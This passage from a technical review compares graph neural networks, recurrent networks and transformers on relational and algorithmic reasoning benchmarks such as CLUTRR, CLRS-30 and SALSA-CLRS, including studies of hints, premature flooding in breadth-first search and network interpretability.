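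Xu and colleagues also trained on subsets of the game's data, which provides the most direct evidence on how many examples the networks need. Going from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised the accuracy of the four-round GNN by 23% and that of Deep Sets by 0.2%. A learning curve often starts flat, then climbs steeply and levels off, so the gain from one doubling depends on where a network is on its curve. The accuracy of Deep Sets might begin to climb after a million games, or it might never climb. Measuring how many examples the GNN saves would require adding data until both networks reached the same accuracy.

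### Subset sum and the choice of graph

In the fourth task, subset sum, the network must decide whether any non-empty subset of six numbers adds up to zero. Half of the 40,000 training examples have such a subset. GNNs, MLPs and Deep Sets all failed, while Neural Exhaustive Search, a network designed for the task, scored 98%. It lists all 63 non-empty subsets and passes each one through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of RNN that learns what to keep in its memory. It then takes the maximum over the subsets. The LSTM and the MLP that follows it only have to learn to tell whether a given subset adds up to zero.

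Xu and colleagues had predicted this failure because subset sum is NP-hard, although the textbook dynamic program solves the problem by listing the totals that can be reached as each number is considered. For the numbers 5, −8 and 3, the reachable totals are 5 after the first number, and 5, −8 and −3 after the second. The third number makes 3, 8, −5 and 0 reachable too, so a subset does sum to zero.

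Adding a digit to each number makes the program's table of totals about ten times larger, so the program does not contradict NP-hardness, which concerns how running time grows with input length. With 30 numbers between −200 and 200, though, the table would have only about 360,000 entries, while an exhaustive search would check about a billion subsets.

A likelier reason for the GNN's failure is its graph, which has one node per number. Each message depends on two numbers, whereas a sum of zero may involve all six. If the graph instead had a node for each running total at each stage, and edges for including or leaving out the next number, the task would be to find whether a path leads to zero. GNNs are well suited to that task, but as with the knapsack problem, whoever builds the graph has already designed most of the algorithm. Neural Exhaustive Search also has much of its algorithm built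 in, because it is given the list of subsets. The experiment is good evidence that matching a network's structure to the algorithm helps, but it doesn't establish that GNNs fail on a problem because it is NP-hard.

### How even the comparison was

All the networks in these experiments received the same information, since a complete graph contains no information about which objects matter to each other. On the treasure tasks, Xu and colleagues tried up to 16 hidden layers of 5,000 units per module for MLPs and Deep Sets, but at most four layers of 256 for GNNs. An MLP with four layers of 5,000 units has about 77 million weights, while a GNN's message network with four layers of 256 has about 200,000. Neither size nor tuning plausibly explains the GNN's lead.

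It is harder to tell which part of the GNN's design is responsible. Like the GNN, Deep Sets ignores order and reuses weights, so its low score on the furthest-pair task suggests that processing objects in pairs matters. As a control, training the MLP on many reshuffled copies of each set would indicate how much of its deficit comes from order alone.

Small synthetic tasks are useful because the labels are exact, the correct algorithm is known, and a researcher can change one feature at a time. They can show that a proposed mechanism operates, but not how common it is in practice. In practical problems, nobody may know the right algorithm, or even which things should count as objects. Xu and colleagues also chose their tasks with the theory in mind, and used only one for each of four categories. Their experiments don't test recurrent networks on their own, only as part of Neural Exhaustive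 Search.

### Relation networks and their recurrent rivals

Earlier experiments by Santoro and colleagues used more realistic inputs. They tested a relation network, which is roughly a GNN with one round, on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures with questions about the objects in them. The network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly. People scored 92.6%, and the best earlier model trained on only the pictures and questions scored 68.5%.

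Part of that gap came from training and tuning. Santoro and colleagues reimplemented the earlier model, tuned it and trained all its parts together, and it scored 76.6%. On questions that compare the attributes of two objects, its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 75.4%, which closed about half the gap to the relation network's 97.1%.

The CLEVR results do not test whether a recurrent network can reason about objects, because no recurrent network processed the objects one by one. The tables do include an LSTM, but in the relation network and competing models it processes the words of the question, while another part of the network processes the picture. The LSTM that scored 46.8% on its own received only the question.

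A simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, gives a cleaner comparison with feed-forward networks. Each picture has six coloured shapes, each a square or a circle. Santoro and colleagues attached either a relation network or an MLP to the same kind of image-processing network. The MLP had the same number of layers and units per layer as the relation network, and more weights in total. Both exceeded 94% on questions about a single object, but on relational questions the relation network stayed above 94% while the MLP levelled off at 63%. On questions about the shape of the nearest or furthest object, the MLP scored 52.3%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing between square and circle.

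The gap was as large when the input was a list of objects instead of a picture. In simulations of ten balls, some joined by invisible springs or rods, a relation network identified every connection correctly in 93% of scenes. An MLP with a similar number of parameters did no better than chance.

The test that came closest to a direct comparison with recurrent networks was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks based on short texts, where a model passes a task if it scores above 95%. The relation network passed 18 tasks, as did the differentiable neural computer, a recurrent network with an external memory. A sparse version of the latter passed 19. On basic induction, the relation network had an error of 2.1%, while both versions of the differentiable neural computer had errors above 50%. The relation network failed the tasks that require combining two and three facts, scoring 91.9% and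 83.5% respectively. The lower score for three facts is unsurprising, since a single round compares sentences only in pairs.

Even here the inputs differed, because the relation network received a separate vector for each sentence while the earlier models read all the words in sequence. Santoro and colleagues say it is unclear how much this helped. They also report only one training run. By 2019 the relation network had lost its CLEVR record, and the leading model was MAC, which reads its input several times and updates a memory after each reading.

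### Recurrent networks on family relations

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that tests relational reasoning on longer problems than those in training. Each example is a short story about a family, and the network must work out how two members are related. For instance, if Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, then Jim is Bob's grandfather. Networks train on stories with chains of two to four relations, or only two and three, and are tested on chains of up to ten, which require combining relations nine times.

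In the original experiments, a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that uses attention to weight incoming messages, did much better than every network that read the text. After training on chains of two and three relations, the GAT scored 100% on new stories of those lengths. LSTMs scored 53% to 58%, and the best text-based model, an LSTM combined with the language model BERT, scored 67%. But the GAT received the family graph itself, while the other networks had to extract the relations from sentences, some with phrasings that did not appear in training.

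In a further experiment, Sinha and colleagues replaced the varied sentences with simple, fixed phrases to separate reading from reasoning. They averaged each network's accuracy over 12 combinations of training and test stories, with various kinds of distracting facts. The GAT, which never saw the text, scored 82% in both versions.

| Network | Varied sentences | Simple phrases |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 47% | 83% |
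| Relation network | 52% | 83% |
| MAC | 53% | 84% |
| GAT, with the graph supplied | 82% | 82% |

The GNN's advantage disappeared with the simple phrases, so most of its original lead came from being given the graph rather than from reasoning better once the facts were clear.

The GAT was also sensitive to changes in the graph. After training on clean stories, its accuracy fell from 100% to 24% when the test stories contained extra facts that created cycles, while the LSTM with attention improved from 58% to 76%. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra text gave clues, for instance about someone's gender. When the training stories contained similar cycles, the GAT scored 98%.

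Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, gave every network the same facts, as a graph for the GNNs and as a list of triples for the recurrent networks. Each triple consists of two people and the relation between them. The table shows accuracy after training on chains of two to four relations. Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, collected these figures and added the last three rows.

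| Network | 5 relations | 8 relations | 10 relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 93% | 73% | 64% |
| LSTM | 98% | 84% | 78% |
| GCN | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| GAT | 99% | 71% | 68% |
| NBFNet | 83% | 53% | 53% |
| Edge transformer | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| EpiGNN | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The LSTM did better than the GAT and the GCN at every chain length from six relations up. Its results varied a lot between training runs, by about 11 points either way at ten relations, so the exact margin is uncertain. But these results give no evidence that an ordinary GNN extrapolates better than a recurrent network on this task.

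The tuning was fairly even, but it may have missed a setting that matters for GNNs. Minervini and colleagues tried recurrent networks with 32 to 512 hidden units and GATs with one to ten attention heads. Their ranges do not include the number of message-passing rounds. The GAT of Sinha and colleagues used three rounds, so no person's vector could reflect a whole chain of ten relations. Minervini and colleagues also tuned each network twice, once on graphs with three edges and once on graphs with nine. The second tuning used information about long chains, so its results are not a pure test of extrapolation.

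The LSTM's success is less surprising given how the task can be solved. A model can follow a chain of relations by keeping the relation found so far and combining it with the next one, going from mother to mother's father to mother's father's brother. If the triples arrive in the order of the chain, an RNN has exactly this structure, since it repeats one update at every step. Alignment would then favour the RNN, although the task is clearly relational. The treasure tasks are different because a set has no natural order and every pair may matter.

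### Designing the message around the rule

Khalid and Schockaert point out that ordinary GNNs are expressive enough to represent the reasoning that CLUTRR requires, so their failure on long chains has another cause. Marking the source node does not prevent this failure. The Neural Bellman-Ford Network (NBFNet) builds its vectors outward from a marked node, but it reached only 53% on chains of ten relations.

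Their own network, the Epistemic GNN (EpiGNN), restricts what the vectors can mean. It marks one of the two people in the question, and every other person's vector is a probability distribution over that person's possible relations to the marked one. A message combines this distribution with the relation on the edge:

$$\phi(f, r) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, r_j\, a_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability that the relation so far is $i$, $r_j$ is the probability that the next relation is $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is a learned distribution over the result of combining the two. For example, suppose someone is the marked person's parent with probability 0.9 and sibling with probability 0.1, and the next edge leads to that person's sibling. If the network has learned the usual rules, the message is 0.9 for uncle or aunt and 0.1 for sibling. The network itself learns abstract basic relations rather than using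 named ones like these.

When several messages arrive at a node, the EpiGNN multiplies them or takes their minimum, entry by entry, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. Either operation keeps only the relations that all the messages allow, which a sum would not do. The network also works through the chain from both ends, because combining relations strictly from left to right can require an intermediate relation, such as "great-cousin", that never occurred in training.

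Khalid and Schockaert then removed one feature at a time, keeping the data and the graph the same. Average accuracy on CLUTRR was 99% for the full network and 94% when it worked from one end only. Accuracy fell to 36% without the requirement that vectors be probability distributions, and to 29% when an MLP followed by a simple multiplication replaced the rule for combining relations. That last version scored 31% on chains of ten, no worse than its average, so it probably had not learned even the short chains properly. All the versions pass messages over the same graph, so message passing alone cannot account for the EpiGNN's success.

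Khalid and Schockaert deliberately used algorithmic alignment in designing the EpiGNN. They modelled it on the algebraic closure algorithm, which keeps a set of possible relations for each pair of objects and rules out those that conflict with other facts. This should matter most when no single path determines the answer. They tested it on RCC-8, a system of eight relations between regions of space, such as one region lying inside another. They trained it on graphs with up to three paths of two to four relations each. Its accuracy averaged 96% over all test sizes and was 80% on the hardest, which had three paths of nine relations. Methods that rely on finding one good path largely failed on this task, although they match the EpiGNN on CLUTRR.

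### Facts off the path and missing graphs

CLUTRR now looks like a narrow test of relational reasoning. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) note in *When No Paths Lead to Rome* that every CLUTRR question reduces to combining the relations along a single path, and that several recent models build in this assumption. Their benchmark, NoRA, includes questions that require facts from elsewhere in the graph.

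In one of their examples, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Under the rules, anyone with a schoolmate is underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome goes through John, but the conclusion also depends on Eve, who is not on that path. An EpiGNN that starts from Mary has no obvious place to record that John is underage, because his vector describes only his relation to her. Das and colleagues found that leading models for systematic reasoning perform poorly on NoRA. A design that closely fits one kind of algorithm may help little with tasks that need another.

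On CLUTRR, accuracy is already nearly perfect when the network is given the graphs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a network that keeps a vector for every pair of people and updates it through each possible third person. The update has the same form as the benchmark's rules, which derive the relation between a and b from those between a and k and between k and b. The network answered correctly on every story of five to ten relations and learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules. Its only errors were on nine short stories for which the benchmark's rules give two different answers.

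Accuracy is much lower without the graph. Mohsenvand connected the network to a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, which read the stories. The combination solved 64.6% of them, while the language model alone solved 33.3%. The best reported result from a frontier reasoning model was 73.2%. Since the same kind of network is almost perfect when given the graph, most of the remaining errors probably come from extracting the relations. An ordinary GNN needs a graph as input, so *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) omits its GNN baseline from a similar task that uses only text.

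Tests on text also involve knowledge and conventions unrelated to a network's structure. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) describes a family puzzle that four language models solved in ordinary words. All four got it wrong when made-up words with explicit definitions replaced "married" and "parent", although the graph was the same. Some of CLUTRR's labels are also disputable, because, as *Less but Sufficient* (2026) points out, certain answers assume that siblings share both parents, which is not true of half-siblings. A network trained on CLUTRR can learn such conventions from the labels, while a language model relying on general knowledge of families may be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

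## Networks trained to execute algorithms

A textbook algorithm has a definite correct output for each input, and a computer can record every step that leads to it. In 2022 Veličković and colleagues used this to build CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty algorithms from the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. Networks are trained on inputs of at most 16 items and tested on inputs of 64, so the scores measure how well they generalise to larger inputs.

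Each training example has an input, the correct output and a series of hints, which record the algorithm's state after each step. For insertion sort, the hints include the positions of the loop counters and, for each element, a pointer to the element that currently comes before it. The standard network encodes the input and the current hints as vectors, runs a round of message passing and decodes the result into the next hints. It then repeats this with the same weights. The training loss adds the errors on the hints to the error on the output:

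$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{hint}}$$

During training, the network can receive the true hints at every step, but at test time it must use its own predictions. Hints resemble the step-by-step labels that Xu and colleagues assumed in their alignment theorem.

SALSA-CLRS, which Minder and colleagues released in 2023, tests networks on a few graph algorithms using sparse graphs. Networks again train on at most 16 nodes, but the test graphs have up to 1,600. One task is breadth-first search, which spreads out from a source one edge at a time and gives each node a parent, the neighbour through which the search reached it. On random graphs of 800 nodes, the benchmark's own networks, trained without hints, predicted the right parent for 98% to 99% of nodes, but they got every node right in at most 4.6% of the graphs.

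Scores on CLRS-30 also measure accuracy on single items, such as nodes, rather than on whole graphs. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out that existing methods solve the Bellman-Ford algorithm and Prim's algorithm with high accuracy per node but poor accuracy per graph. Where the code needed to measure accuracy per graph was unavailable, the paper estimates it by raising the accuracy per node to the power of the number of nodes. For 64-node graphs, this formula gives about 60% of graphs entirely correct when accuracy per node is 99.2%, and about 4% when it is 95.2%. The true figures may be higher, because errors can cluster in a few graphs.

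### Scores by type of algorithm

Three GNNs in the table below keep one vector per node. Triplet-GMPNN, by Ibarz and colleagues (2022), also computes messages for triples of nodes. G-ForgetNet restricts its memory of earlier steps, and the third GNN aggregates messages with an LSTM. The two newest networks, one from *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) and the other from Mohsenvand, keep a vector for every pair of items and update it using each possible third item. All figures are percentages correct at 64 items. In the last two columns, each algorithm has its own network.

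| Type (number of algorithms) | Triplet-GMPNN | G-ForgetNet | LSTM aggregation | FloydNet | Mohsenvand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (4) | 75.6 | 78.1 | 94.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Searching (3) | 58.8 | 63.8 | 82.9 | 91.6 | 99.6 |
| Divide and conquer (1) | 76.4 | 79.0 | 83.5 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| Greedy (2) | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Dynamic programming (3) | 82.0 | 86.7 | 42.7 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
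| Graphs (12) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.1 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Strings (2) | 49.1 | 54.7 | 49.1 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Geometry (3) | 94.1 | 95.1 | 88.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| All (30) | 80.0 | 82.9 | 75.8 | 96.6 | 97.0 |

Mohsenvand also trained a single network on all thirty algorithms at once, which did slightly better, at 97.2%. Choosing between two designs for each algorithm raised the average to 98.0%, though Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results.

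The GNNs with one vector per node do best on algorithms in which each node can update its answer from its neighbours' answers. Triplet-GMPNN and G-ForgetNet both score at least 96% on breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm and shortest paths in graphs without directed cycles. Both score far below their averages on some other algorithms. They score 0.5% and 6.3% respectively on quickselect, which finds an item of a given rank by repeatedly splitting a list, and 48.5% and 56.3% on the Floyd-Warshall algorithm.

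Alignment accounts well for the Floyd-Warshall result. The algorithm keeps a table of distances between all pairs of nodes, so a network with one vector per node has to fit a whole row of the table into each vector. The two networks with pair vectors score 96.2% and 99.7%. Mohsenvand tested this directly by replacing the pair vectors with one vector per item. Accuracy stayed within half a point on 12 algorithms, including Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm and all four sorting algorithms, but on the other 18 it fell from an average of 97.4% to 61.3%. Those 18 include all-pairs shortest paths, spanning trees and the dynamic programs, where the update often goes through a third item. The comparison rests on one training run, but a general difference in quality would not easily explain a loss this large and selective.

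A weak score can result from too little training data, as string matching shows. On the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, which looks for a short string inside a long one, Triplet-GMPNN scores 19.5% and G-ForgetNet 12.5%. FloydNet scored only 27.4% when trained on the benchmark's fixed set of examples, but 99.4% with the same settings and an unlimited supply of new examples. The same change raised its average over all thirty algorithms from 90.1% to 96.6%, so the gap between old and new networks is partly due to differences in training data.

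### When hints get in the way

Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet with and without hints, which are labels for an algorithm's intermediate steps. Hints clearly improved scores on six algorithms. The largest gain was on depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it can before turning back. The score there rose from 75% to 100%. But with hints, the score fell from 94% to 25% on binary search and from 96% to 64% on Floyd-Warshall. If hints made the steps easier to learn, they should have helped on almost every algorithm. However, the networks with hints had 8 layers and those without had 32 to 80, because predicting hints takes a lot of memory, so hints may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

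In a test of other designs on random graphs of 160 nodes, hints also lowered accuracy on Dijkstra's algorithm. Accuracy for the three SALSA-CLRS networks fell from 84% to 53%, from 97% to 92% and from 76% to 25%.

The four sorting algorithms take the same kind of list and must produce the same sorted order, but they differ in their hints and number of steps. Triplet-GMPNN scores 87% on insertion sort but only 49% on heapsort. Mohsenvand's networks, which train without hints, score at least 99.9% on all four. Hints seem to help only if the network can readily carry out the steps they describe.

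### A matching structure that training does not fill

Some algorithms remain difficult even for a network with the right structure. One dynamic program in CLRS-30 builds the binary search tree with the lowest expected search cost. Up to details of indexing, it fills in a table with the update

$$T(i,j) = \min_k \big\{ T(i,k) + T(k,j) \big\} + W(i,j)$$

where T(i, j) is the lowest cost for the items from i to j, k is the item at the root, and W(i, j) is the total probability of searching for anything in that range. The update goes from a pair of items through a third, just as Mohsenvand's network does, yet the network scores only 82.7%.

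To find out why, Mohsenvand wrote the recurrence into a version of the network as a fixed program, and did the same for two other dynamic programs. All seven such networks gave exact answers. When the search-tree network had to learn the program's tests from a random start, it reached only 74.6%. A search of all 219,672 programs in a small grammar showed that the examples contained enough information. Only six programs fitted 200 training inputs, and all six were the same recurrence written differently and were right on every test input.

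Mohsenvand designed the grammar knowing the answer, so the listing does not show how to discover the recurrence unaided. But it does rule out a lack of expressivity or of data as the reason for the low score. The low score comes from training by gradient descent on final answers alone, which the alignment theorem does not cover.

The network makes errors in finding strongly connected components, the groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another, for a different reason. In most of these errors, it identifies the right component but the wrong entry point, a node with an incoming edge from another component. Small training graphs rarely contain components with several entry points. Mohsenvand looked for these missing cases by changing small graphs one edge at a time and keeping those for which several trained networks gave different answers. Adding these graphs to the training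 data raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.1%.

### Order, memory and discrete states

Three changes to the standard GNN put alignment to a sharper test, because each removes a specific mismatch between the network and the algorithms.

*Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Kaijia Xu and Veličković, 2024) replaces the order-independent aggregation with an LSTM, which reads a node's incoming messages one after another. The network is therefore no longer permutation invariant. Lists have a natural order, and sorting algorithms work through them in sequence, so an LSTM can carry a running result from one element to the next. In graphs, the numbering of the nodes is mostly arbitrary. Algorithmic alignment therefore predicts that the LSTM will improve performance on lists and reduce it on graphs.

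The scores that Yu and colleagues collected largely support this. The LSTM scored 93% on heapsort, compared with 49% for Triplet-GMPNN, and 87% on quickselect, compared with 0.5%. It did worse on finding articulation points, the nodes whose removal would disconnect a graph, scoring 26% compared with 91%.

Other results fit less well. The LSTM scored 65% against 78% on binary search, although the input is a sorted list, and 25% against 92% on matrix chain order, a dynamic program that also works on a list. One can reconcile the matrix chain result with alignment afterwards, because the algorithm combines answers for many overlapping stretches of the list instead of making a single pass from left to right, but someone who had only divided the tasks into lists and graphs would have predicted it wrongly.

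The second change removes the network's memory of earlier steps. A standard network carries a hidden vector for each node from step to step, in addition to the hints. Bohde and colleagues observed in 2024 that the algorithms in CLRS-30 do not need this memory, since each intermediate state determines the next. In Bellman-Ford, for example, the new distances depend only on the current distances and the edge lengths. Their ForgetNet therefore rebuilds its vectors at every step from the input and its own predictions of the current hints. A network with a memory has to learn to ignore it, and small training graphs give it few steps in which to learn this.

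The scores in the table are for G-ForgetNet, a variant with a gate that can restore some of the memory. It beats Triplet-GMPNN on 24 of the 30 algorithms, raising the score on insertion sort from 87% to 98% and on Prim's algorithm from 88% to 95%. On depth-first search, the score falls from 100% to 74%.

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova went further and forced each node into one of a fixed set of states after every step. They handled numbers such as distances separately and used attention that selects a single message instead of blending several. If the algorithm has discrete states, this should stop small errors from building up, as the threshold does in the proof of exact execution by Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues. In tests, the network executed several graph algorithms perfectly on graphs larger than those it was trained on. It has finitely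 many possible transitions, so one can check each of them.

However, it learned those states from the hints. Without hints, it labelled only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs. Rounding alone is also not enough, since Mahdavi and colleagues found no gain from rounding a network's hidden vectors to discrete codes.

Mohsenvand combined the ideas behind the second and third changes without using hints. One version of the network uses numbers only by comparing them, and it rebuilds its state at every step from the input and from yes-or-no bits it has computed. Twelve of the thirty algorithms also use their input numbers only in comparisons, and on nine of these, this version was right on every test input. A second, related version solved depth-first search on every graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes, whereas the network that carries real numbers from step to step scores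 73% at 64 nodes. This second version needed as many steps as the graph has nodes, because depth-first search is inherently sequential.

### Breadth-first search on deep, dense graphs

A network can score well on CLRS-30 without being able to follow long paths. In the official 64-node test for Bellman-Ford, the shortest-path trees are only four to seven edges deep. Mohsenvand trained a network on eleven of the harder algorithms and tested it on chain-shaped graphs of the same size. It scored 51% on Bellman-Ford, even though 49% of the nodes were unreachable and the correct output for each of these was simply a pointer to itself. A version in which some channels can double their reach at every step scored 97%.

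Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, studied this kind of failure in detail on the breadth-first search task from SALSA-CLRS. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. The correct update marks a node as reached if any of its neighbours has been reached. Their network takes a maximum over the neighbours' marks, so it can represent this update in a single round.

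The network has about 200,000 weights and updates each node's hidden vector with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also included each node's degree, divided by eight, as an ordinary input feature, although breadth-first search doesn't require it. They trained 23 copies of the network from different random starts on 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes.

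Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then built test graphs that are both deep and dense. Each is a chain of up to 64 groups of 16 nodes, with every node in a group connected to every other and two edges joining each group to the next. The longest chains have 1,024 nodes and are 77 edges deep on average. Seventeen networks were perfect on the long chains. The other six followed the search exactly at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search had reached them, a failure the researchers call a premature flood. In one case, a network first marked nodes too early at step 16 and had marked the whole graph by step 17. On the longest chains, the six networks marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early.

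All six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues had proved that such solutions exist, and ordinary training produced one in about a quarter of these runs. The training graphs did little to prevent this, since the search finishes within five steps in 99% of them, and only 156 of their 61,200 nodes are still unreached after step five.

Depth alone does not cause the flood. All 23 networks were perfect on mazes about 400 edges deep, where nodes have two neighbours on average, and the six faulty ones were also perfect on chains of groups of four or eight. A node in a group of 16 has at least 15 neighbours, so its degree input is at least 1.88. In the training data, the average degree input is 0.62, and only one node reaches the maximum of 1.88.

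Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi changed trained networks without retraining them and confirmed that the degree input sets off the flood and the hidden vectors carry it. Fixing the degree input at 1.0 for every node made all 23 networks exact on every test set. Raising it to 1.9 on a maze made all six faulty networks flood there too. Resetting the hidden vectors to zero every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five of the six. The sixth floods within five steps, so a reset every four comes too late to help much.

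One possible explanation is that the hidden vectors count steps, since "after five steps, everything has been reached" is a nearly perfect rule on the training graphs. To test this, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi held the degree input at a typical value for the first k steps and then restored the true value. Suppose a network normally floods at step 16 and k is 32. If it counts steps, it should flood as soon as the true input returns, at step 33. If only the unusual input pushes its vectors towards the flood, it should flood 16 steps after that input returns, at step 48. One such network flooded at step 40. By a criterion set in advance, none of the six networks counts steps. In three, the vectors drift under the unusual input, and the other three fall between the two explanations.

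The next table shows how changes to training affected the failure. The second column counts the networks that made any errors on the two longest kinds of chain. The third gives per-node accuracy on random graphs of 800 nodes that are dense but only about four edges deep.

| Change to training | Failures on deep, dense graphs (of 23) | Accuracy on shallow, dense graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 58% |
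| Remove the degree input | 0 | 100% |
| Add 200 dense graphs | 0 | 100% |
| Add 2,000 deep, sparse graphs | 1 | 44% |
| Carry no hidden vectors between steps | 0 | 69% |
| Carry them, but send no gradient back through them | 0 | 77% |
| Start from random hidden vectors | 1 | 54% |
| Remove the degree input and sum over neighbours instead of averaging | 15 | 90% |
| Replace the GRU with a simpler additive update | 23 | 38% |

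Carrying no hidden vectors is close to ForgetNet's design, and the result supports the reasoning behind that design. But it leaves many errors on the shallow graphs because the network still reads the misleading degree. Blocking the gradient gave no floods in this set of runs, but the difference between six failures and none is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Even with the gradient blocked, all three networks that the researchers probed flooded once the degree input was raised far enough.

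The row with sums shows that a network can fail even when it doesn't read the degree directly. A sum over 15 neighbours is far larger than a sum over five, the typical number in training, so the result still depends on the degree. Some of these networks flooded and others stalled, marking nodes too late or never. In total, 25 networks failed with sums, including ten trained with the gradient blocked. Rescaling the sum of hidden vectors to match five neighbours repaired 15 of the 25. The guarantee by Wittig and colleagues also does not cover ordinary sums.

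Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also found floods in networks that come with SALSA-CLRS, which they trained with the benchmark's own code. These networks do not use node degree and they aggregate with a maximum, so the first explanation does not apply. Among runs that had learned the 16-node graphs, three of seven flooded for the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), one of ten for the Pointer Graph Network (PGN) and none of eight for a recurrent GNN. Each of the four faulty networks began flooding at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense chains, and their typical onsets were steps 18, 28, 39 and 94. That looks more like counting, but the researchers did not examine what information these networks carry from step to step.

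This second failure almost never shows up in the benchmark, because on most of its test graphs the search ends before step 18. The exception is a set of 1,600-node graphs, where one GIN flooded on 199 of the 200 examined. Even the networks that marked nodes at the right time did badly at naming parents on the deepest chains, where their average accuracy ranged from 21% to 48%, compared with 19% for a trivial rule.

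The study covers only one algorithm, and the rate of six in 23 comes from one design and one training schedule. But a single counterexample still refutes the idea that a network must have learned the right update if it can represent that update and fits every hint.

### Inside a network that sorts

A network can also reach the right answer by steps other than those in its hints. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort and measured its output error and hint error separately. The output error fell quickly, while the hint error hardly fell. They then applied the part of the network that reads out the final answer to the vectors after every step.

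Insertion sort needs 14 or 15 steps on lists of 16 numbers. In a test on 64 such lists, the vectors already gave a fully sorted order for 13 lists after three steps, 32 after four and 52 after ten. Mylonas and Spyropoulos followed only the first 1,000 training steps, whereas Yu and colleagues trained for 40,000, so the hints might have had more influence later in training. They also caution that an early answer does not show which sorting method the network uses.

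The network's structure suggests which algorithm it may have learned. The output is a pointer from each element to the one before it in sorted order, which is the largest element smaller than it. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the elements smaller than 4 are 2 and 3, so 4 points to 3. On a complete graph, every element can receive messages from all the others and find its predecessor this way in one round. Insertion sort moves one element at a time and leaves most of the network idle at each step. If the network does something like the one-round method, it has learned an algorithm that fits its structure, as alignment predicts, but not the algorithm the researchers intended.

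Mylonas and Spyropoulos next built a network to follow insertion sort. They connected only neighbouring positions in the list, gave each position one of six discrete roles and supplied the result of every comparison. An extra node gathered information from the whole list to detect when an element had reached its place. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. When they removed the extra node's training signal for whether the current insertion had ended, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16. The information was available in the network, but training on the roles and values did not lead the extra node to use it.

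Other researchers examine the weights as well as the intermediate answers. *Mind the Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compares conventionally trained networks with networks made by neural compilation, which writes an algorithm directly into the weights, on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. Compilation shows that suitable weights exist, so any difference in behaviour comes from training, not expressivity. MINAR, a method from February 2026, recovers the circuits in trained GNNs, which are the parts of a network that together carry out a computation.

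Mohsenvand inspected a network that scored perfectly on breadth-first search on 64-node graphs and found little that resembles the textbook algorithm. The network has 128 internal channels, each of which tests relations between items. Mohsenvand compared them with dozens of relations that the algorithm might use, such as whether two nodes share an edge or which is closer to the source. At the step where the network gives its answer, 82 channels were active, and only seven of them closely matched relations on the list. The perfect score therefore leaves most of the network's method unexplained. The mismatch is not evidence that the network is wrong, because the other active channels may compute something useful that was not on the list.

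In a simpler network, inspection can show whether the method is correct for inputs of every size. Mohsenvand trained small networks to decide from a list of parent-child statements whether one person is another's ancestor. Each network stores only yes-or-no bits for each pair, so a finite table fully describes its behavior. Of the 28 networks trained on this and a similar task, 23 learned their task. Two finite checks on their tables proved all 23 correct for any number of statements, provided the statements contain no cycles and the network receives them correctly.

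One of the other five networks was right on 2,996 of 3,000 random tests. Its table shows that it moves along a chain of ancestors at a fixed speed, so it needs 200 steps for a chain of 100 statements. The proved networks double their reach and finish within 11 steps. Random tests rarely contain long chains, so the network's accuracy barely reflected this difference.

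## Comparisons with transformers and recursive networks

In most of the experiments so far, the GNN received the relevant graph as part of its input. The graph may help without being necessary. Transformers are a good way to test this because attention lets every item draw on every other, and the model learns from the data which ones matter. A designer can restrict attention to the edges of a graph, supply the graph as ordinary data, or leave the graph out.

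### Putting a graph into attention

Stoll, Müller and Morris (2025), in *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice*, describe a general way to give a transformer a graph. The method adds a number $B_{ij}$, the attention bias, to the score $W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_j$ for each pair of nodes before the scores become attention weights.

A mask sets the attention bias to 0 for neighbours and −∞ for all other pairs. Non-neighbours then get a weight of exactly zero, so the transformer passes messages only along the graph's edges. A finite bias lets every pair interact but still indicates which pairs are neighbours.

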